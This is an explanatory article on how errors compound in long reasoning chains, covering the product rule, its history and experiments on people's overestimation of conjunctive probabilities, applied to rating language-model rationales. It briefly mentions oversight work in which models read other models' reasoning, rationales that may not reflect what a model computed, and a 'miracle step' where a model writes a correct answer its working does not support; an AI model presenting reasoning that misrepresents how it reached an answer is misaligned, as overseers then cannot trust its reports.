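# Underestimating how errors compound in long chains of reasoning

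## Steps, chains and the arithmetic of compounding

A conclusion that depends on many steps is less reliable than any one of them, because each step is another chance to go wrong. If errors in different steps are independent, the probabilities multiply, so twenty steps that are each 95 percent likely to be right have only about a 36 percent chance of all being right. In experiments, people usually overestimate such combined probabilities. This mistake matters more now that people grade language models' written reasoning, which can run to dozens or hundreds of steps.

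### A short rationale and its parts

Suppose someone asks a language model how many 2.5-litre tins of paint a room needs. The room measures 6 metres by 4, its walls are 2.5 metres high, the door and the window together take up 5 square metres, the walls get two coats, and a litre covers 10 square metres. The model answers "four tins" and writes out its reasoning:

1. The four walls together are 2 × (6 + 4) = 20 metres long.
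2. At 2.5 metres high, they have an area of 50 square metres.
3. Without the door and the window, 45 square metres remain.
4. Two coats make 90 square metres, which takes 9 litres.
5. Three tins hold only 7.5 litres and four hold 10, so the room needs four tins.

Each numbered line is a *step*, a claim or inference that can be right or wrong by itself. The five lines form a *chain*, a series of steps in which later ones use earlier ones and the last gives the conclusion. The whole text is a *rationale*, or chain of thought, the written reasoning that a language model gives before or with its answer. A *rater* is a person or another model that judges the rationale.

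How to divide an argument into steps is partly a matter of choice. Line 4 contains a doubling and a division, which a stricter reader would count as two steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, count steps only within a decomposition that they fix beforehand. The choice does no harm as long as the reliability assigned to each step is adjusted to match (two steps at 95 percent each, merged into one, make a step at about 90 percent). But a count such as "forty steps" means little without the reliability of each step.

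Why would anyone rate a rationale instead of just checking the answer? Often because they can't check the answer. Developers first had models write out their reasoning in order to improve performance, but, as Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) note in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, users now treat the text as an explanation and judge from it whether a response deserves trust. (The text need not be a faithful record of what the model computed. The arithmetic below concerns only the argument on the page.)

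Training is another reason to check reasoning. A mathematical proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so someone has to read it. For *Hard2Verify*, a collection of model-written solutions to olympiad problems, mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Their grades are used to test automatic graders, since people cannot audit every solution that a model produces in training. Oversight is also a reason. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read other models' reasoning to try to catch a bad process behind an acceptable output. In each of these settings, a rater who gives the whole text a single verdict has to somehow combine the chances of error in all its steps.

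### The product rule

The correct way to combine them follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write $S_1$ for the event that step 1 is right, $S_2$ for the event that step 2 is right, and so on. For two steps,

$$P(S_1 \text{ and } S_2) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1),$$

where the upright bar means "given that". In words: take the share of rationales in which step 1 is right, and then, within that share, the part in which step 2 is right as well. Now treat "steps 1 and 2 are both right" as one event and bring in step 3 in the same way. Continuing to step $n$ gives

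$$P(\text{all right}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times \dots \times P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor on the right is a *step reliability*, the probability that a step is right given that the steps before it are right. The *product rule* is the same equation in words: the probability that all steps are right is the product of their step reliabilities.

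The derivation does not assume that the steps are independent. Liu and colleagues note this for their own version, where the chain rule gives the product "without independence between steps". Each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps being correct. In the paint example, the reliability of line 4 is how often models get it right when they start from a correctly derived 45 square metres, rather than how often they get that kind of step right in general. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound...*, study questions that require looking up several facts in turn, and they define every probability in their product as conditional on all the earlier look-ups having succeeded.

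The more familiar formula, $p^n$, holds under two extra assumptions, that every step has the same reliability $p$ and that steps succeed or fail independently. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, present it only as a baseline, because a reasoner may recover from an error and because dependence between steps can move the true figure far above or below $p^n$. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software calls, one model succeeded on 94.9 percent of single segments. The formula gives about 35 percent success over twenty segments, but the observed rate was 72.7 percent.

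With those assumptions in place, repeated squaring gives the figure for twenty steps at 95 percent by hand:

- 0.95² = 0.9025
- 0.95⁴ = 0.9025² = 0.8145
- 0.95⁸ = 0.8145² = 0.6634
- 0.95¹⁶ = 0.6634² = 0.4401
- 0.95²⁰ = 0.95¹⁶ × 0.95⁴ = 0.4401 × 0.8145 = 0.358

About 64 chains in 100 therefore contain at least one wrong step, even though 19 steps in 20 are sound. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in *Of Reasoning* that a chain of reasoning is no stronger than its weakest link, but this gives only an upper limit on the chain's strength. Here each step has a 0.95 chance of being right, while the whole chain has a 0.36 chance.

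### How length and reliability trade off

The same calculation for other values, again with equal and independent steps, gives these probabilities that the whole chain is right:

| Step reliability | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.122 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.358 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |
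| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.905 | 0.368 |

Three cells are nearly the same: 0.358 for 20 steps at 95 percent, 0.366 for 100 steps at 99 percent and 0.368 for 1,000 steps at 99.9 percent. In each of them the error rate times the number of steps equals one. To see why that matters, write $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ for the error rate of a step and take logarithms, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) does in a model of failure on puzzles with long solutions:

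$$\ln p^n = n \ln(1 - \varepsilon) \approx -\varepsilon n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

The expected number of wrong steps is $\varepsilon n$. A chain with one expected error has a probability of about $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, of containing no errors. That probability is about 0.61 with half an expected error and 0.14 with two. The approximation is slightly high (0.368 against an exact 0.358 for the standard example) because $\ln(1 - \varepsilon)$ is less than $-\varepsilon$.

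When $\varepsilon n$ is much smaller than one, the approximation simplifies further to $1 - \varepsilon n$, or one minus the sum of the error rates. For five steps at 99 percent, this gives 0.95, close to the exact answer of 0.951. The shortcut breaks down for longer chains, giving zero for twenty steps at 95 percent.

How long can a chain get before it is as likely as not to contain an error? Setting $p^n$ equal to one half and solving for $n$ gives

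$$n_{1/2} = \frac{-\ln 2}{\ln p}.$$

At 95 percent step accuracy, the half-length is 0.693 / 0.0513, or 13.5 steps. It rises to 69 steps at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Dividing 70 by the error rate in percent gives roughly the same results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the general form, $\ln s / \ln p$ for any success rate $s$, on the explicit assumptions that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. They find this encouraging, because an improvement from 95 to 99 percent looks minor in tests of single steps but makes the half-length five times as long.

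The formula also gives the reliability each step needs for the whole chain to meet a target. For a chain of twenty steps to be right 90 percent of the time, each step needs a reliability of $0.9^{1/20} = 0.9947$, or about 99.5 percent. That is one error in 190 steps, compared with one in 20 at 95 percent reliability. Over 100 steps, the requirement rises to 99.9 percent. Liu and colleagues express this as a limit on error: if $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure for the whole chain, each of $N$ steps may fail with a probability of at most $1 - (1 - \delta)^{1/N}$. They also give a simpler and slightly stricter limit, $\delta / N$. For a 10 percent risk over twenty steps, this is a 0.5 percent chance of failure per step.

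### Sound steps, sound chains and right answers

Suppose the paint rationale goes wrong at line 3, where the model subtracts 2 square metres for the window but forgets the door, leaving 48 square metres. Two coats take 9.6 litres, so the answer is still four tins. The answer is right and four of the five inferences are good, but the chain as a whole is faulty.

It is easy to confuse the reliability of a typical step, the probability that every step is right, and the probability that the answer is right. The product rule gives only the probability that every step is right.

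Even the reliability of a typical step depends on a marking convention. Lines 4 and 5 now reason correctly from a wrong number. Sinha and colleagues would mark them right, because their measure of step accuracy covers only the move from one state to the next, whether or not the earlier state was correct. Pandit and colleagues would mark them wrong, because they follow the strict marking of mathematics competitions and give no credit for a step that derives from a mistake. The same rationale therefore scores 80 percent under the first convention and 40 percent under the second. The product rule uses a different figure, the chance that a step is right when every earlier step is right, so lines 4 and 5 don't count toward it once line 3 is wrong.

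Under the strict convention, the annotators of *Hard2Verify* marked more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps as right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions as right from beginning to end. One early error makes every later step that uses it wrong, so the wrong steps come in runs. It would therefore be a mistake to use the share of right steps as $p$ in $p^n$.

A chain of reasoning can contain an error and still reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions that three leading models had written for 79 difficult physics questions. For each solution, they recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, where the first error occurred, if there was one. They counted a step as an error if it committed to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They did not count trying an approach and dropping it, or making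 a plausible claim with an incomplete justification. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and an error in the reasoning, and 83 had a wrong answer.

So 65 percent of the answers were right but only 55 percent of the chains were, which means about one right answer in six rested on a faulty argument. The exact split is uncertain because it is hard to agree on which steps are faulty. The study's human and AI annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79 percent of the solutions they both covered, and an author decided 16 of the 24 awkward cases.

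If a chain with no errors always leads to the right answer, the two probabilities stand in a simple relation:

$$P(\text{answer right}) = P(\text{all right}) + P(\text{some step wrong}) \times P(\text{answer right} \mid \text{some step wrong}).$$

In the physics sample, 24 of 107 broken chains, or 22 percent, still reached the right answer. At that rate, the standard example of twenty steps at 95 percent produces a right answer about half the time (0.358 + 0.642 × 0.224 = 0.50), although the reasoning holds up in only 36 percent of cases. The 22 percent is specific to those questions. A broken chain has roughly an even chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and almost no chance when the answer is a six-digit number.

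Rounding saved the answer in the paint example, but flawed reasoning can also reach a correct answer in stranger ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several from mathematics. A solver may try small numbers, find some solutions and never show that there are no more, or use a false pattern that happens to give the correct count within the range the question covers. In the "miracle step" of the title, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line writes the correct answer, x = 73, which does not follow from its working.

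### Where the idea comes from

In 1699 George Hooper, an English bishop, calculated how credible a report remains after passing through a series of equally credible reporters. David Hume applied the same idea to a single reasoner in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, section 1.4.1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He points out that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them are not, so confidence in a proof should reflect how often such reasoning has failed before. His example is bookkeeping. Nobody is quite certain of the total of a long column of figures, but the sum consists of additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. He concludes that even a single addition is only probable. This is the product rule in reverse, since a product below one must have a factor below one. Hume then argues separately that every judgment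 calls for a further judgment about one's own reliability, and so on until no belief remains. Arithmetic alone does not support that conclusion, since infinitely many factors below one can have a product well above zero, as in (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten German V-1 missiles of the Second World War all failed, despite high-quality parts and close attention to detail. Robert Lusser, a mathematician consulting for the developers, then derived the law that the reliability of a series system, which works only if every component works, is the product of the reliabilities of its components. A US military handbook available from NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command for ships, credits the underlying idea to Eric Pieruschka instead, but notes that the formula is sometimes called Lusser's law.

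## Experiments on how people judge conjunctive events

Psychologists have studied how people estimate the probability of *conjunctive events* since at least the 1950s, mostly with gambles, spinners and boxes of marbles. A conjunctive event happens only if all of its component events happen. Completing seven steps of reasoning without an error is one example. Drawing seven red marbles in a row is another, and there the experimenter knows the correct probability.

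### Overestimation and the conjunction fallacy

Suppose nine marbles in ten are red, and someone draws a marble and puts it back, seven times in all. The chance that all seven are red is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Someone who estimates it at 0.80 commits *conjunctive overestimation*, judging a conjunctive event more probable than it is. An estimate of 0.95 is a worse mistake, the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a conjunction more probable than one of its own components. Seven reds cannot be more likely than one red, which has a chance of only 0.90.

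In the best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found the same pattern in each of two waves.

The conjunction fallacy has attracted far more research than overestimation, perhaps because it is easier to detect. Researchers only need to see that someone rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its components, so they don't need to know how likely Linda is to be a bank teller. To measure overestimation, they need either the true probability of the conjunction or the product of the person's own estimates for its components. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation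 of Conjunctive Probabilities*, note that hundreds of studies have examined conjunctive judgments, but almost all tested whether people's estimates were consistent and hardly any tested whether they were accurate.

People can avoid the conjunction fallacy and still greatly overestimate the probability of a long series of events. With two events at 0.90 each, an overestimate that avoids the fallacy lies between 0.81 and 0.90. With seven such events the range is 0.48 to 0.90, and with twenty steps at 0.95 each it is 0.36 to 0.95, so the error can exceed half the probability scale. The error can be large even with two events. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome...*, give the example of a doctor who assigns 0.70 to each of two events and 0.69 to both together. The doctor has not committed the fallacy, but the product is 0.49.

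### Early experiments with gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Paul Slovic compared two kinds of gamble with equal chances of winning. One paid out if a single event of probability $p$ occurred. The other required four events, each of probability $p^{1/4}$, whose product is $p$. If the single event had a chance of 0.41, for example, each of the four would have a chance of 0.80. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) reports that people were much less willing to play the single-event gamble. This preference is only indirect evidence of how people judged the probabilities, because some may have liked a game with four parts.

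Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, simulated situations in which success depends on choosing correctly at each of several stages, such as picking the right transport for each leg of a journey. Fischhoff gives their main figures. For three events with a chance of 0.5 each, subjects estimated the chance of all three at 0.30, when the true value was 0.125. For three events at 0.25 each, they estimated 0.11, when the true value was 0.016. These estimates were too high by factors of about two and a half and seven. Both were still below the chance of a single event, so the group as a whole overestimated without committing the conjunction fallacy.

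Cohen and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which many people seemed to add the chances at different stages instead of multiplying them. Plain addition can't explain the new figures, since three chances of 0.5 add up to 1.5.

Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) returned to choices between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe one of the problems in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. It involved three bets:

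| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Seven reds in seven draws, from a bag that is 90 percent red | 0.48 |
| Red on a single draw, from a bag that is 50 percent red | 0.50 |
| At least one red in seven draws, from a bag that is 10 percent red | 0.52 |

Most people preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red. In both comparisons they chose the less likely event. The probabilities were so close that a wrong choice barely reduced the chance of winning, and the choices show only which event people ranked higher. A simple liking for complicated gambles doesn't explain the results, because people avoided the bet on at least one red, which also takes seven draws.

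The third bet is a *disjunctive event*, one that happens if at least one of its components happens. Its probability is one minus the chance that none of the seven draws is red, or 1 − 0.9⁷. People who underestimate the chance of at least one red must therefore overestimate the chance of no red. In a chain of reasoning, underestimating the chance of at least one error is the same mistake as overestimating the chance of none.

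All of these gambles repeat much the same kind of event. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, used both repeated and unique events, with and without causal links between them, and asked for answers as either percentages or chances. Her results suggest that people use different strategies in different situations, and that all of them produce estimates that are too high. Overestimation is therefore probably not limited to one kind of event, and it may not have a single cause.

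### Fischhoff's spinners

Baruch Fischhoff ran the most thorough of these studies. He chose spinners, which are discs with a black sector and an arrow, because they are easy to understand. They carry no associations that might distort a judgment, and people can see how likely each arrow is to land on black.

His subjects were paid volunteers recruited through advertisements in the University of Oregon's student newspaper. Each judged twelve sets of three spinners, giving the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The instructions explained how to write small answers, for example that 0.006 means 6 chances in 1,000. Four sets had a true probability of 0.125, four had 0.016 and four had 0.002 (roughly 1 in 8, 1 in 64 and 1 in 500).

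The 210 subjects in the main study each worked with one of four versions. In the plain version, 62 people judged the spinners. Another 53 imagined that they would win $100 if all three spinners landed on black. In the third version, 59 people imagined the same lottery, but with the spinners played one at a time and the game ending at the first miss. The other 36 saw no spinners and read the three chances as percentages.

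Only 22.3 percent of the subjects never rated a set as more probable than its least likely spinner, even though Fischhoff allowed a margin of 0.02 for people who misjudged the size of a sector. About 12 percent broke the rule on all twelve sets. He called people coherent if they broke it at most twice, which 45 percent managed, and noncoherent if they broke it ten times or more, as 27 percent did. The average estimates, across all four versions, were as follows:

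| True probability | All subjects | Coherent subjects | Noncoherent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.322 | 0.149 | 0.528 |
| 0.016 | 0.135 | 0.039 | 0.303 |
| 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.194 |

The noncoherent subjects gave nearly a one-in-five chance to events with a true probability of 0.002. The coherent subjects' estimates were close to correct for events with a true probability of 0.125, but by Fischhoff's reckoning their estimates for the 0.002 events were at least five times the true value. The estimates were also too similar to one another. The most likely sets are about 60 times as probable as the least likely, but the coherent subjects' average estimates differed only by a factor of ten.

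The average estimates for very small probabilities exaggerate people's errors in judging conjunctions, for two reasons. First, when the true probability is 0.002, estimates can be too high by much more than they can be too low, so a few wild guesses pull up the average. If 49 people answered correctly and one said 0.5, the mean would be 0.012, six times the true value. Second, people overestimate small probabilities even when there is nothing to multiply. When subjects judged a single spinner with a sector of 0.002, their average answers ranged from 0.007 to 0.010, so part of the coherent subjects' error at 0.002 did not come from judging conjunctions.

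That explanation does not apply to the noncoherent subjects, who judged single spinners about as well as everyone else and went wrong only when they had to combine three. Studies in this field still rarely use events as unlikely as Fischhoff's. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024), which reviews articles published between 1983 and 2016, found almost no data on events with probabilities below 0.1.

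Changing the presentation made no consistent difference to the estimates. People were no more hopeful when offered an imaginary prize and no more careful when the spinners were played in sequence, and percentages worked no better than pictures. In a further study, the three spinners represented the chances that a landfill leaks toxic chemicals, that a person comes into contact with them and that the person falls ill. The 115 people who answered every question averaged 0.297, 0.141 and 0.077 for the three target probabilities, almost the same as with spinners alone. Whether the person at risk was the subject or somebody else made no difference.

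Fischhoff then had 43 of these people make up their own events, such as an international event with a 75 percent chance of happening, and judge how likely combinations of three unrelated ones were. In 42 percent of cases, they rated the combination as more likely than its least likely event. People who often broke the rule in this task also tended to break it in the landfill task (the correlation was 0.58), so the error seems to depend at least partly on the person.

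The answers also depended on how evenly the probabilities were spread across a set. Three spinners at 0.5 each have a joint probability of 0.125, and so do three at 0.25, 0.595 and 0.841. Coherent subjects gave sets of three equal spinners estimates about twice as high, on average, as the most uneven sets with the same true probability. They seem to have noticed a weak spinner when there was one. In an equal set, no spinner stands out as the likely point of failure, although the overall chance of failure is just as high. The effect disappeared in the group that read percentages and was not significant among noncoherent subjects. The weakest spinner always came first, so a bad first impression may partly explain the low estimates for uneven sets.

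#### Asking the question in other ways

To test whether people understand the odds but are bad at putting them into numbers, Fischhoff gave other subjects blank spinners and asked them to colour in sectors so that the chance of three blacks would be, for example, 25 percent. Each sector should then cover 63 percent of its disc. On average people coloured 38 percent, which gives a joint chance of less than 6 percent. For a target of 0.2 percent, they coloured about 3 percent of each disc instead of 12.6 percent. They made the sectors far too small because they expected three of them to give a much higher joint chance than they do. This is the same error in reverse, and people made it even though they didn't have to write down a probability.

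The size of the error is also fairly similar across laboratories. For three events at 0.5, subjects estimated 0.34 in Fischhoff's study and 0.30 in Cohen and colleagues' study. For three events at 0.25, the estimates were 0.13 in Fischhoff's study, 0.11 in Cohen's and 0.15 in Bar-Hillel's, all at least seven times too high.

After judging the twelve sets, subjects said how many they would expect to win if all twelve were played. The correct answer is 0.57, but the groups' averages lay between 3.1 and 3.6, which is more than even their own inflated estimates for the individual sets implied. They also estimated the chance of winning at least once. The averages, from 0.35 to 0.54, were near the true figure of 0.455 because two errors roughly cancelled. Subjects overestimated the chance of winning each set, but they underestimated how quickly such chances build up, since their own estimates for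 the sets implied a chance between 0.72 and 0.84.

Twelve single spinners, whose chances of landing in the black ranged from 0.002 to 0.841, gave a cleaner test because subjects had judged each of them quite accurately. If all twelve are spun, at least one is practically certain to land in the black. Subjects' estimates for the individual spinners implied a probability of 0.996, but their average answer was 0.67. That answer gives twelve misses a chance of about one in three, while their individual estimates implied about four in 1,000.

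### Learning the chances from experience

Fischhoff's subjects could see the chances, but Nilsson and colleagues had people learn them through observation, which is closer to how people learn how reliable something is. In their first experiment, 29 students at the University of Basel looked at five coloured boxes on a screen, each holding a mixture of solid and striped marbles. Most were psychology students who had taken at least one statistics course. The students watched 40 marbles come out of each box in proportions that exactly matched its contents, so a box with 95 percent solid marbles produced 38 solid ones.

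The students then typed the probability of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or of drawing two particular marbles from two boxes. More accurate answers raised their chance of a bonus. They judged ten single draws and twenty pairs, each twice, and then repeated the whole procedure.

Participants' estimates for single draws were too high by an average of only 0.03 in the first round and 0.04 in the second, but their estimates for pairs were too high by 0.18 and 0.17. About half of the answers for pairs showed the conjunction fallacy. Watching more marbles raised the correlation between estimated and true probabilities for pairs from 0.41 to 0.62. Participants became better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, but they still overestimated their probabilities by about the same amount.

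The small average error for single draws makes the students look somewhat more accurate than they were. For the black box, which was 95 percent solid, they put the chance of drawing a solid marble at 0.83 and a striped one at 0.24. The first estimate is too low and the second too high, so the errors largely cancel in the average. But errors that cancel in this way cannot easily explain why the estimates for pairs were so consistently too high.

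The second experiment had 41 students and four boxes, in which 25, 40, 65 and 85 percent of the marbles were coloured. This time the students saw 100 marbles from each box before each of three rounds of questions. Twenty-one students had to rely on memory, as in the first experiment. They judged single draws to within 0.03 on average but overestimated pairs by 0.19, 0.22 and 0.20 in the three rounds. The other 20 could see their own earlier estimates for the single draws. Their average error on pairs was smaller, at 0.08, but still significantly above zero.

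Both experiments paid bonuses, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the errors. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, also suggests this. It found that payment raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.4, so if 30 percent of people answered correctly without payment, about 38 percent would with it. The size of the payment made no difference.

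### Physicians' estimates

Arkes and colleagues surveyed 215 American physicians about two-stage outcomes in their own specialties. The survey was prompted by a real case in which poor advice about probabilities preceded a child's death after a prolonged labour.

In one scenario, 67 obstetricians considered a baby lying brow first. A normal delivery requires the baby to turn into a deliverable position and the mother to then deliver it from there. In another, 84 lung specialists considered a nodule found by chance on a scan. A biopsy reveals cancer only if the nodule is cancerous and the biopsy detects it. Both groups estimated the probability of the whole outcome first and then of each stage. A third survey gave 64 other obstetricians the delivery scenario but asked about the two stages first.

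| Survey | Committed the fallacy | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, whole outcome first | 74.6% | 12.8 percentage points |
| Lung nodule, whole outcome first | 86.9% | 19.8 percentage points |
| Delivery, stages first | 70.3% | 18.0 percentage points |

The overestimates are measured against the product of each physician's own two estimates. There was no true value to check the answers against, and the physicians disagreed widely about the stages. In the first delivery survey, their estimates for one of the two stages ranged from 2 to 93 percent. Whatever the true values were, only one physician in 215 gave an overall probability exactly equal to the product of the two parts. Years of practice had no significant effect on the size of the error in any of the surveys.

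The percentages for the fallacy are somewhat high because Arkes and colleagues counted an answer as fallacious even if it only equalled the probability of one stage, unless the physician thought the other stage certain. Under Fischhoff's criterion, those answers would not have counted. This convention does not affect the overestimates, but calling them overestimates assumes that the two stages are the only way to reach the outcome. That is reasonable for the biopsy, apart from occasional false positives. It is less reasonable for the delivery, since a baby lying brow first can sometimes turn in more than one way. An obstetrician who was considering another way would have been right to give a probability above the product of the two stages.

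### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments involve few components. The physicians and the Basel students combined two events, Cohen's and Fischhoff's subjects combined three, and Slovic's combined four. The longest series are Bar-Hillel's seven draws and Fischhoff's twelve misses, and both come from questions about a single bet or a single batch of spinners. None of the experiments tracks how the error grows as the number of components rises from two to twenty.

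The components are also less reliable than most steps in competent reasoning. The largest black sector in Fischhoff's sets of three covered 84 percent of the disc, and most were far smaller. Only Bar-Hillel's bag and the fullest of the Basel boxes reached 90 percent or more. Even at higher probabilities, an experiment with few components would reveal little. Two events at 0.95 have a joint chance of 0.90, so a person who ignored the second event would overestimate the joint chance by only 0.05. The experiments do not cover cases such as twenty steps at 95 percent, where much larger errors are possible.

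Apart from the physicians and the people who invented their own events, subjects read the probabilities, saw them as black sectors or learned them by watching marbles. A reader of an argument, by contrast, has to estimate how reliable each step is. A mistake in that estimate could make the final judgment worse, or could improve it if the estimate is too pessimistic.

The task differed from judging a rationale mainly because the subjects had no reasoning to read. The spinners stop independently of one another, and looking at one longer does not reveal where it will stop. A written step includes its working, so a reader can sometimes find the actual error in it, as someone checking the paint calculation could notice that it left out the door.

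## Why the estimates are too high

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people overestimate the chance that a series of events will all occur. The explanations predict similar estimates for two or three events but very different ones for a long chain. The table shows what four of them predict for a chain of twenty steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, where the correct answer is 0.358.

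| Explanation | What people do | Estimate for twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Start from the chance of one step and adjust too little | 0.65, if they adjust halfway |
| Weighted averaging | Average the steps instead of multiplying them | 0.95 |
| Noise | Reason correctly from faulty recall | 0.37 to 0.38 |
| Belief rounding | Treat every step they have accepted as certain | 0.95 to 1 |

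All four figures stretch ideas that psychologists tested on only a few events or stages.

### Starting from a single step

Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by *anchoring*, which means starting from an available number and adjusting too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent for those who started from 10 and 45 percent for those who started from 65.

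An anchor can also come from an unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then extrapolate, but not far enough. This makes the estimate too low when the product grows with each factor. A product of probabilities shrinks instead, so stopping early makes the estimate too high. If each of twenty steps has a 95 percent chance of being right, someone who stops multiplying after three steps has 0.86, while the full product is about 0.36.

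For conjunctive events, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the anchor is the stated probability of a single stage. They give no formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea:

$$\text{estimate} = p - k(p - p^n).$$

Here $k$ is the share of the necessary adjustment that a person actually makes. At $k = 0$ the estimate stays at $p$, and at $k = 1$ it is correct. With $k = 0.5$, twenty steps at 95 percent give an estimate of 0.95 − 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.358), or 0.65. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but the average estimates that Cohen, Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel collected for three equally likely events imply similar values, between 0.43 and 0.60. Whether people would make the same share of the adjustment with twenty steps is unknown.

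The formula also accounts for both mistaken preferences in Bar-Hillel's bets. At $k = 0.5$, it gives an estimated chance of 0.69 for seven reds in a row and 0.31 for at least one red in seven draws, while the true chances are 0.48 and 0.52. The estimate for the single draw stays at 0.50. Any value of $k$ below about 0.95 puts the three bets in the wrong order.

Experiments with random walks, processes that move up or down by chance at each stage, suggest that the overestimates are not just optimism. Gneezy and Das (1996), in *Experimental Investigation of Percieved Risk in Random Walk Processes*, described a process that starts at a value X and, at each of ten stages, rises by 1 with probability $p$ or falls by 1 with probability $1 - p$. People estimated the chance that it would finish at X or higher. If $p$ is 0.6, that chance is 0.83, because a small advantage builds up over ten stages,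 but people's answers centred on $p$ itself. Gneezy (1996), in *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, likewise found that people underestimated long-run success in walks with an upward drift, because their estimates stayed close to the probabilities for a single stage. Optimism would have made these estimates too high, not too low. People seem to underrate the effect of repetition whether it helps them, as in these walks, or hurts them, as in a chain that needs every step.

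### Averaging instead of multiplying

Answers that centre on $p$ amount to no adjustment at all, which suggests that some people may never try to multiply. Nilsson and colleagues tested the idea that people take a weighted average of the two probabilities and give more weight to the lower one:

$$\text{estimate} = \beta \times \text{lower} + (1 - \beta) \times \text{higher}, \qquad 0.5 \le \beta \le 1.$$

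With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller probability, events at 0.50 and 0.80 give an estimate of 0.56, compared with a product of 0.40. This rule may be easier to apply mentally than multiplication, since it means adding a large part of the smaller number to a small part of the larger. It also ranks pairs of events well. In earlier computer simulations with imprecise estimates of the components, a weight of 0.8 gave the highest correlation with the true probabilities. Nilsson and colleagues therefore fixed the weight at 0.8 in advance, so the averaging rule, like multiplication, had no free parameter to fit to the data.

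The rule explains why watching more marbles made students better at ranking pairs of draws without reducing their overestimates. The students had better information, but the formula they applied to it still gave estimates that were too high.

They put each student's estimates for single draws into both formulas and checked which result came closer to that student's estimates for pairs. In the first experiment, they did this only for students who gave consistent answers. Averaging came closer for 14 of 19 students in the first round and 13 of 21 in the second, but only the first-round majority was statistically significant. In the second experiment, averaging came closer for 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory. Among the 20 who could see their earlier estimates, it came closer for only 10, and the two rules did equally well for one.

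The drop from 18 of 21 to 10 of 20 fits the view that people average because multiplying remembered numbers is hard. But the averaging rule was compared only with multiplication, not with anchoring. For students working from memory, its typical error was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large, though smaller than the 0.25 for multiplication.

Because the rule's weights add up to one, the estimate for a chain whose steps each have a probability of 0.95 is also 0.95, whether there are two steps, twenty or a thousand. Someone who averages this way would overlook the number of steps but still notice a weak one. If one of twenty steps had a probability of only 0.50 and received 0.8 of the weight, while the others stayed at 0.95, the estimate would drop to 0.59 (the true figure would be 0.19). Applying the rule to longer chains extends a two-component model well beyond the data behind it.

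Some of Fischhoff's spinner results look as if subjects averaged the chances of the individual spinners. In his sets of three equal spinners, each spinner's chance was about 0.50, 0.25 or 0.13, depending on the set. The noncoherent subjects, who nearly always committed the conjunction fallacy, gave average estimates of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.19 across all sets, equal and uneven, with the same joint probabilities. These estimates are slightly above the chances of one equal spinner, as expected if subjects were averaging, because the uneven sets have higher averages.

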